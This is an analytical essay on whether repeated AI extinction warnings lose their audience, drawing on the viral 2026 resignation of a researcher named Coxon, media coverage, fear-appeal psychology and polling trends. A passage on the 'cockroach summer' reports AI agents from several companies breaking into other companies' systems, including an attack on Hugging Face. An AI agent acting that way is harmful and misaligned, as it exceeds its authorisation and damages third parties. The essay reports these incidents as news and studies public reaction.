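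The preference for bad news extends beyond one American website. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested people in 17 countries on six continents. According to University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, about 1,100 participants watched seven BBC stories on a laptop while sensors on their fingers measured their pulse and how well their skin conducted electricity. On average, they reacted more strongly to negative stories. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied so much that the researchers thought there was a large audience for good news too. The participants also could not choose what to watch, whereas a viewer at home can change the channel when a story is disturbing.

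Chris Hayes, a presenter on the American news channel MSNBC, thought that covering climate change drove viewers away. In July 2018, after a writer complained that television failed to cover the subject with enough urgency, Hayes replied that almost without exception it had been "a palpable ratings killer. so the incentives are not great" (quoted in Grist, 2018). Columbia Journalism Review acknowledged that he had made an effort, and he had spent a whole week on climate change during the 2016 election campaign.

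Environmental journalists disputed his remark. According to Public Citizen, Eric Holthaus replied that a climate article he wrote for *Rolling Stone* was the most shared in the magazine's history. Both men could be right if people are more willing to share a frightening article than to watch an hour of frightening television. Hayes's later climate special had mixed results. Mediaite's *MSNBC’s Ratings Dip For Two-Night Climate Change Special Hosted By Chris Hayes* reports that it drew 1.26 million viewers on the Thursday, more than CNN's 1.04 million but far fewer than Fox News's 2.76 million. Among viewers aged 25 to 54, CNN drew more viewers than MSNBC.

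His remark is one presenter's impression of one subject, a danger that viewers had been hearing about for 30 years, but it is still useful evidence against the idea that catastrophe stories always attract an audience. People click on bad news a little more often than on good news, but that advantage can easily disappear when the subject is familiar and nothing has happened recently.

### A hundred million views

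This suggests that Coxon should have had a small audience. In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Two of them had also announced their resignations on X. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril".

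| Post on X | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 100 million | Within days |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | 169 million | By 13 September |

These counts cover different periods, and paddo's figure of 169 million is for a thread of seven posts. But differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Sharma and Coxon issued their warnings only seven months apart.

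Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger over AI companies' data centres. Data centres were hardly a political issue when Leike resigned. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built nearby, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. People who resent AI companies for raising their bills may welcome an insider who accuses those companies of recklessness, even if they have never thought about extinction.

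This fits the dates of the three resignations, but it does not explain why Coxon drew so much more attention than an open letter issued that July. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed the letter, which asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Data centres were already unpopular by then, and the signatories outranked Coxon, but by Lichtenberg's account the letter drew a much smaller response.

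Support from named colleagues helps to explain the difference. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The timing also fits, because reporters could quote a second insider, who had given a number, before most readers had heard of Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was already reporting Hubinger's reply at about 12:30 a.m. in California on the night Coxon posted his thread.

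The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* offers another explanation, describing a "cockroach summer" of unsettling discoveries about AI. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own agents had broken into other companies, and in late August investigators revealed that the first attack had been far larger than anyone had thought. Leike and Sharma had resigned before any of this came out, and the July letter came before the most alarming details. Downs thought a dramatic series of events like this could make the public notice a problem.

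Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a self-reinforcing process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma. A cascade can explain how his thread grew once it was popular, but not why it became popular when Sharma's didn't.

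The answer may be partly luck. An influential account may have shared the thread early, or the ranking software may have shown it at a good moment. An example with invented numbers shows how much such accidents can matter. If every 100 people who see a post cause another 90 to see it, who cause another 81, and so on, the post will reach ten times its starting audience. If every 100 cause another 99, it will reach 100 times its starting audience. A 10 per cent difference in how readily people pass on a post can therefore make a tenfold difference in how many see it.

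The break-ins and the colleagues' support seem to explain the timing best, with data centres providing a receptive audience. But Coxon's success is a single case in which all of these conditions were present at once, so nobody can tell from it how well he would have done without any one of them.

### What the numbers leave out

Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts on X", but the figure counts views, and one person who sees a post three times can add three views. View counts measure a post's reach but not its author's credibility, because a view shows only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, not that the person read it, believed it or thought well of its author. Someone who shares a warning to mock it adds to the total as much as someone who shares it in fear.

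View counts on X also leave out everyone who heard the warning elsewhere. Hinton explained his departure from Google to the *New York Times* in 2023, so these counts would miss most of his audience. Television interviews added an unknown number of people to Coxon's audience.

Book sales measure a smaller but more committed audience, since buyers have to pay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025, more than two years after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so readers had not tired of him. However, many buyers will already agree with the book, and its bestseller status does not show how many finished it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu disliked the book but answered it with an essay about its evidence, which few people would do for a post on X.

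### Did journalists question the warnings?

Many critics thought the press had simply repeated what Coxon and Hubinger said. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) believed both men were sincere and blamed the interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball thought the next question should have been "so that's it? That's all you've got?" He also complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10 per cent.

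The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Prospect, made a broader complaint about who counts as an expert. She said reporters too readily believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect gives the example of the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire, who replied "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate to her. Gary Marcus also addressed a presenter, putting Anderson Cooper's name in the title of his rebuttal of Coxon. Jones wrote in October that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence".

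Some of the criticism was also careless. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had claimed that, and CNN's interview did include Coxon's view that there was no immediate risk of extinction.

Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, apparently a translated Fox News column, defends the newsrooms. It admits that the reporters and commentators covering AI have little idea how serious the threat is, but argues that people who cover everything from politics to war can't be expected to know if the industry itself cannot agree. It also argues that most of the media had not joined the pessimists, though the volume of coverage had added to the sense of crisis.

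This is a reasonable excuse for failing to settle the question, but not for failing to ask what the estimate rested on or what would change the speaker's mind, which an interviewer can do without technical training. The lack of such questions probably left audiences poorly informed. In the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) judged that the coverage had left them "uncomfortably short on answers".

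Gentle interviews help people who warn of catastrophe reach more viewers at first, but may harm their credibility later, because viewers are more likely to mistake "could" for "will" when interviewers never press for dates and probabilities.

Ball also quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, who said that the posts got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". Sharma's million views suggest otherwise. There had been plenty of earlier resignations over AI safety, and editors and social media users mostly did not make sensations of them.

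### From September to November

On 13 November Coxon tried again, posting a chart that Anthropic had shown to investors before its stock market flotation. He took the chart as a sign that Anthropic's methods for training AI were improving faster and faster, and said it had been a major factor in his decision to leave. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), the post passed 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's resignation had drawn and less than a hundredth of the total for Coxon's September thread.

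Downs would have predicted the fall, but it is weak evidence that people had lost interest in the danger. A technical argument about a chart with no numbers on its vertical axis was unlikely to draw as many views as a resignation. Infobae also reported the post only a day later, so it may have reached more people after that. A million views is still a large audience for someone who was almost unknown in August.

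The press had not stopped covering Coxon either. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the news agency AFP interviewed him outside its headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on AI that can build its own successors. By then some of the attention had moved from his warning to his character. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carried the interview, describes a talk at Stanford University ten days earlier, where he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" and explained why he was keeping them: "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him on social media, and within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

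None of his forecasts had failed in those two months. People ridiculed him for a remark about his shares, and that remark threatened the reputation for sincerity that had made him a good witness.

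## How audiences respond to repeated frightening messages

A warner can lose an audience by frightening people too much. This differs from the mockery of Coxon in November, which was over a remark about money and did not depend on fear. Listeners who find a subject unbearable may stop following it, persuade themselves that it is exaggerated or turn against the person who raised it, possibly long before anyone knows whether the warning was right. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns about health and, later, climate change. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat.

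### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, now the standard account. In this model, a listener first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she is capable of taking it (self-efficacy).

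*Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a chapter on the Extended Parallel Process Model, shows two processes that can follow a frightening message. In danger control, people think about the danger and act to reduce it. In fear control, they try to manage their fear instead. According to *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from the American research consortium ORAU, people who see no way to reduce a risk distance themselves from it emotionally or deny it, so a frightening message that doesn't explain how to reduce the risk can backfire.

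A tornado warning fits this model well. A family that hears one believes the storm may kill them, knows that a basement would protect them, and can get there in a minute. An extinction warning describes the most severe harm possible but offers no comparable protection. A reader who believes it can write to a politician or join a protest, so her self-efficacy may be high. But she may reasonably doubt that her letter would restrain several companies and the governments competing to lead in AI, so her response efficacy is low. The model predicts that she will protect herself from the fear, perhaps by reading something else or deciding that the experts exaggerate. A more vivid warning would increase her fear without giving her anything more to do.

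Some people who warn about AI ask for something specific, such as a pause in training or a ban on AI that can build its own successors. But only companies and governments could carry out either request, and an ordinary reader could only express support.

The model also makes a shrinking audience harder to interpret, since people may stop reading about extinction because they don't believe the warnings, or because they do and can't bear them. Unconvinced readers would need better evidence that the danger is real, but that evidence might drive frightened readers further away, and they would need something useful to do instead.

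People who expect catastrophe do not always despair. According to a UCI School of Social Ecology summary of research on apocalyptic beliefs, people who believed the world would end soon were more likely to support extreme action against current threats. Billet, the researcher, also says that dread of climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Both may be true of different people. A survey of this kind can't show whether the belief makes people support extreme action or some other outlook leads to both.

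### Do fear appeals work?

In an early experiment in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school pupils talks about tooth decay that differed in how frightening they were. The mildest talk improved the pupils' dental habits most and the most frightening one improved them least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. People stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the communicator, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. Aggression towards the communicator is the reaction most likely to damage a warner's credibility.

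Professionals still disagree about whether frightening messages, known as fear appeals, work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while another American organisation, the Drug Free Action Alliance, considers them ineffective. The largest attempt to settle the question is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues. They pooled 248 samples containing 27,372 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of people in the comparison groups.

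Fear appeals had a larger effect when they told people what to do, as Witte's model predicts, and when they recommended a one-time action. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the model's prediction that a message without a remedy will do harm. Most of the messages concerned health, though, and health risks often have an obvious remedy even when the message leaves it out. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows she could stop smoking.

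Campaigners also want people to act, but few studies measure that. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination, strengthened people's intentions to vaccinate, and encouraged them to look for information and share it. Only one of the studies measured whether people were vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus worked no better with a fear appeal than without one.

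### Dire messages about climate change

Climate change is closer to the AI case than tooth decay is, because no individual can prevent it alone. In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole described two studies of how people responded to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but seldom made people feel that the problem had much to do with them. Images connected with everyday concerns were better at making it feel relevant.

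In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages could make people doubt climate change. They had 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article that opened with data from the UN's climate panel and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed most firmly that the world is just and that people get what they deserve. Feinberg and Willer thought that catastrophe threatens this belief, and that some people protect it by rejecting the evidence.

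In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting either that justice prevails or that it often doesn't. They then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that those given the optimistic sentences were 29 per cent more sceptical afterwards and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their carbon footprints. Everyone saw the same videos, so the experiment did not test whether milder ones would have worked better. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the videos, told Kaplan that strong messages still have a place in "activating people who are already with you".

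Both experiments were very small. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), a plan for replications that Feinberg co-wrote, describes the original studies as underpowered, meaning that they had too few participants to give a reliable answer. The plan called for 6,860 participants, about 48 times as many as in 2011. The original results justify looking for a backfire effect but are weak evidence that one exists.

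Some evidence that frightening climate messages work has also failed to replicate. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening message made young adults see climate change as riskier and strengthened their intention to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found, among 10,527 participants, that telling people that scientists agree on the human causes of climate change slightly strengthened their belief in it. Adding that scientists also agree it is a crisis made no further difference. A single alarming message seems to have less effect than either defenders or critics of such messages expect.

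### Sharing a message and acting on it

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), included 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of 11 short interventions proposed by experts or, in the control group, read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Participants could also have up to eight real trees planted by completing pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

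The gloomy message raised the share of people willing to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention. Belief in climate change hardly changed under any intervention. The one that raised belief most made climate change feel closer in time and place, and it added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale where the average was already about 86.

The gloomy message also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that it may have made individual effort seem futile, which is close to Witte's prediction. But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five other interventions increased planting.

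People who were willing to share the tip also tended to plant more trees, so the results do not show that sharers are lazy. The message increased sharing without increasing tree planting. The difference was sharpest among people who doubted climate change. The gloomy message made them more willing to share the tip but less supportive of climate policies. A campaigner who looked only at the number of shares would have thought that the message was persuading them.

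This fits the Upworthy study's suggestion that fear may influence what people share more than what they read. It also means that people who shared Coxon's thread did not necessarily support what he wanted.

### Trusting the person who sent it

None of these results concerns trust in the sender. People may believe a frightening message but think less of the sender, for instance because he seems to enjoy frightening people, or they may reject the message while accepting that he means well. Trust in the sender is the most important outcome for judging whether warnings damage the credibility of those who issue them, but few experiments on frightening messages have measured it.

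van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, did measure it. They showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson, who was pessimistic, optimistic or neutral about the future of the planet. In the pessimistic version he wrote that he was "extremely scared". Participants then rated his credibility on eight qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

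| Wilson's tone | His credibility | Emotional intensity of the post | Reader's perception of climate risk | Reader's willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5.01 | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.10 |
| Optimistic | 5.02 | 3.98 | 4.80 | 3.99 |
| Neutral | 4.86 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.11 |

Only the differences in emotional intensity were statistically significant. Pessimism made the post more upsetting but did not change how much people worried about the climate or what they were willing to do about it. It didn't damage Wilson's credibility either. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings, it is unlikely to have lowered the credibility rating by more than about 0.05 points compared with the neutral post. If some readers became aggressive towards the communicator, as Janis and Feshbach would predict, there were too few of them to lower the average.

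The result is reassuring for people who issue warnings, within limits. Wilson had no earlier forecasts for readers to hold against him, most of them had already heard scientists describe the danger he feared, and he wrote to them only once. Ripberger and colleagues did find that people who thought the Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted it less. Together, the two studies suggest that audiences object more to inaccurate forecasts than to gloomy ones.

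What audiences learn about the person giving a warning may matter more than the person's tone. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for an American experiment, cites a study in which short biographies made scientists seem more trustworthy. Van Eck and van der Meer cite evidence that climate scientists may lose credibility if people think the scientists have large carbon footprints. Coxon's career and his shares affected his reputation in much the same way.

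### A steady diet of bad news

Almost all of these experiments tested one exposure lasting a few minutes. Participants had to keep Wilson's post on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the interventions in the 63-country study had to take no more than five minutes on average. These experiments therefore can't show how people respond to hearing an alarming message every week for three years. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive alarming or neutral messages from the same sender for months, and periodically ask them whether they still trusted that sender.

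Most of the participants had been hearing warnings about climate change for much of their lives, so the experiments measured the effect of one more warning. That may be why the effects were so small. In the 27-country experiment, both messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them, which fits the pooled studies of message fatigue. This doesn't prove that repetition was the cause, because people who had heard a message often may differ from others in many other ways.

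Surveys of news avoidance (deliberately limiting one's exposure to news) cover longer periods. Richter (2026), in *Bad News Overload?*, cites the Reuters Institute's latest *Digital News Report*, an annual international survey. Across 48 countries, 42 per cent of respondents sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The figure had already reached 38 per cent in 2022, before the AI warnings reached a mass public, so those warnings can't explain most of the rise. In the 2025 edition, avoiders most often cited the effect of the news on their mood. Another common reason was that they could do nothing with the information, which Witte would call low efficacy.

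Someone who sometimes avoids the news may still see plenty of it. Avoidance reduces the audience for everyone in the news, including people who think the warnings are nonsense, so it doesn't make those who issue warnings less believable than their critics.

Trust in news is also falling. CLEAR Europe's summary of the 2026 report puts it at 37 per cent globally, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. But people who distrust news in general can still trust particular sources. According to DCU's *News avoidance at highest it has ever been in Ireland* (2026), the share of Irish people who trust most news most of the time fell from 51 to 42 per cent in a year, yet they continued to trust the major news brands. Someone who issues warnings could likewise keep the trust of people who no longer trust the programmes that interview him.

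Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so they can show how individuals change, which annual surveys of different people can't. The Reuters Institute surveyed a British panel during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its members followed coverage closely when the crisis began, but the share who often or always avoided the news rose from 15 per cent in mid-April 2020 to 22 per cent about a month later.

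A longer American study found that fear can also keep people watching. In *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (2019), Rebecca Thompson and colleagues followed 4,165 people from the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 to the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Those who consumed more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. People with more symptoms later worried more about future attacks and other disasters, and those who worried more consumed more coverage of the Orlando shooting. The study can't rule out that anxious people were drawn to such coverage from the start, and it measured distress, not trust in the journalists.

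The two panels concerned different crises, but repeated bad news may well drive some people away while holding the attention of those it frightens most. A warner's audience could then stay about the same size for years while its members changed. The people who left would include many who were only mildly concerned, and an AI warner who wants majority support for new laws would need to persuade those people.

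## How the public has responded to AI extinction warnings

Researchers have partly tested the self-defeat argument when they have shown people a warning about AI and asked what they thought. If people have stopped believing AI warners or are sick of hearing from them, another warning should have little effect. Most of the warnings tested had some effect, at least for the few minutes that the studies cover.

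### What a single warning does

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

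The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The effect was small, but people still responded to a new warning after a year of them in the open letters and interviews of 2023.

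Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign of this, and readers of the extinction headlines stayed more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift away from immediate harms.

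Real articles and videos appear to have shifted opinion more, though the studies that used them are much weaker. *Paper Summary*, a 2023 post, describes ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran in the United States and the Netherlands. In each, 50 people saw an article or video about the danger, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears or an explanatory article from Vox. Across all 500 participants, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. *AI x-risk in the news* describes how the organisation repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023. The average rise ranged from about 4 to 11 points and was largest after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

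Neither study had a control group. Participants gave a number, read an article about extinction and then answered the same question again, so they could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The Observatory also campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, so it had a stake in the result.

The same weakness affects a study of an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, Kestin put objections to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per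 cent.

The median answer moved up by only one of the seven ranges people could choose from. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Another 40 filled in the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5 per cent.

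The newest of these experiments used longer texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people in this group who passed a reading test had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society afterwards. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not, which is strong evidence of a shift but doesn't show how large it was.

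Readers of the packet also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the opinion closest to an extinction warning. A frightening text may therefore turn people against AI in general without persuading them of the particular danger it describes.

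In the Harvard study, estimates rose less among people who had already heard more about the arguments. The average increase was 12 points among those who had heard a little, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Message fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary learning, because people have less reason to change their minds when they hear an argument they already know. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the smaller increase among the well-informed was not due to a higher starting point.

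### Believing the warning and trusting the warner

These studies measured what people thought about AI, not what they thought of those issuing the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, none of which was trust in the messenger. People who issue warnings could lose credibility even if they persuade readers that AI is dangerous, and could keep it even if they don't.

The closest thing to a test of credibility is *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an unpublished master's dissertation by Johanna at the University of Oxford. It describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article covered only the dangers, while the hopeful one drew attention to promising efforts to reduce them. The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most. Of those who read it,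 9 per cent called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect on their ratings. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was still highest after the fearful article. Average support for regulation by a federal agency was highest after the hopeful article, although the difference between the three articles was small enough to be chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. The second reason fits Witte's model, in which frightened people need to believe that a remedy will work.

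This seems to conflict with the study of the fictional Professor Wilson, whose pessimism about the climate did not damage his credibility. But readers in that experiment judged Wilson himself, while Johanna's readers judged an article. Johanna also used only one article for each tone, so the hopeful one may have been more believable because it described actual research, not because of its tone. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Neither study tested whether people would believe the same author's next article.

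The Existential Risk Observatory asked participants whether they trusted the outlet, rather than the person giving the warning. More than 80 per cent of those who saw items from the *Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* had some trust in the source, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for two items from Fox News. About half of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or mentioned it for the first time, after seeing the more trusted items, compared with about 30 per cent after the Fox News items. With only 50 people per item, chance could just about explain a gap of that size, and the Fox News video raised people's extinction estimates about as much as the *Economist* did. If the pattern is real, a trusted outlet makes a warning more persuasive, and someone whose own reputation had suffered might still persuade its readers.

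### A danger that people accept and set aside

Persuading people that a danger exists is easier than getting them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared extinction with other reasons for acting on AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which message in each set would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets, drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

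Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Extinction came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, and its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they can't connect with their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. Their method also only compares the messages' persuasiveness with one another. One message would come last even if people found all of them persuasive, so the test doesn't show that extinction warnings have no effect or put people off. It does suggest that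 a campaigner with 30 seconds of a stranger's attention would do better to talk about work or children.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out. The British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

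In a poll of 3,008 registered voters the following summer, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25 per cent who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

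Saying these voters "don't care" is a little unfair. Some may have been thinking of extinction in a distant century, and others may think that voting can't affect it. But they present warners with a different problem from the one Ó hÉigeartaigh described, in which leaders in 2028 ignore the warning because they think it has proved foolish. These voters accepted the warning but kept worrying about other things.

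### The same question since 2023

If the public were losing faith in extinction warnings or tiring of them, fewer people should worry about extinction over time. Checking this requires asking the same question at different dates, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such long-running data on AI is rare. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

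| Date | Concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | Not given |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The first two figures come from two 2023 YouGov sources, the third from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the last two from YouGov (2025).

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June 2025 survey. If the other surveys were similarly precise for their size, the drop from 46 to 43 per cent during 2023 could be chance, but the drop to 36 per cent by late 2024 is too large to be. The recovery to 43 per cent is probably real, though only just outside the margin, and it brought concern close enough to its April 2023 level that the difference could be chance.

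Fatigue alone would produce a steady fall as people heard more warnings, so it can't explain the rise in the first half of 2025. The cry-wolf effect can't explain it either, because there had still been no catastrophe. Both would have seemed good explanations up to the end of 2024, when two years had passed without one. If either was having an effect, something else must have outweighed it in 2025.

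The dip may have had more to do with too few warnings than too many. Wilson observes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extinction risk seemed to have secured a place in public debate after ChatGPT's release, but then mostly dropped out of the major media. People tend to think less about a danger when they hear less about it. If that explains the dip, more coverage would revive their concern, whereas if they were tired of warnings, more coverage would be useless. YouGov also took its first reading at an unusual time, on 3 April 2023, within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause and days after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Concern may have been temporarily high and then subsided.

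People who followed the subject most closely did not seem tired of it. Nanji reports that in the late 2024 survey, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 per cent of Americans overall. Worried people may read more about AI, so this doesn't prove that knowledge sustains concern. But if exposure caused fatigue in most people, the best-informed group would probably not be the most concerned.

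The rise in 2025 coincided with a general turn against AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society grew from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March and 47 per cent in June. Between March and June, more people also became very concerned about deepfakes, lost creativity and dependence on technology. Fear of extinction may have risen as part of this broader shift, with the warnings contributing little.

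Fear of job losses is a less convincing explanation for that period. The share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. This fear may matter more for later changes. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

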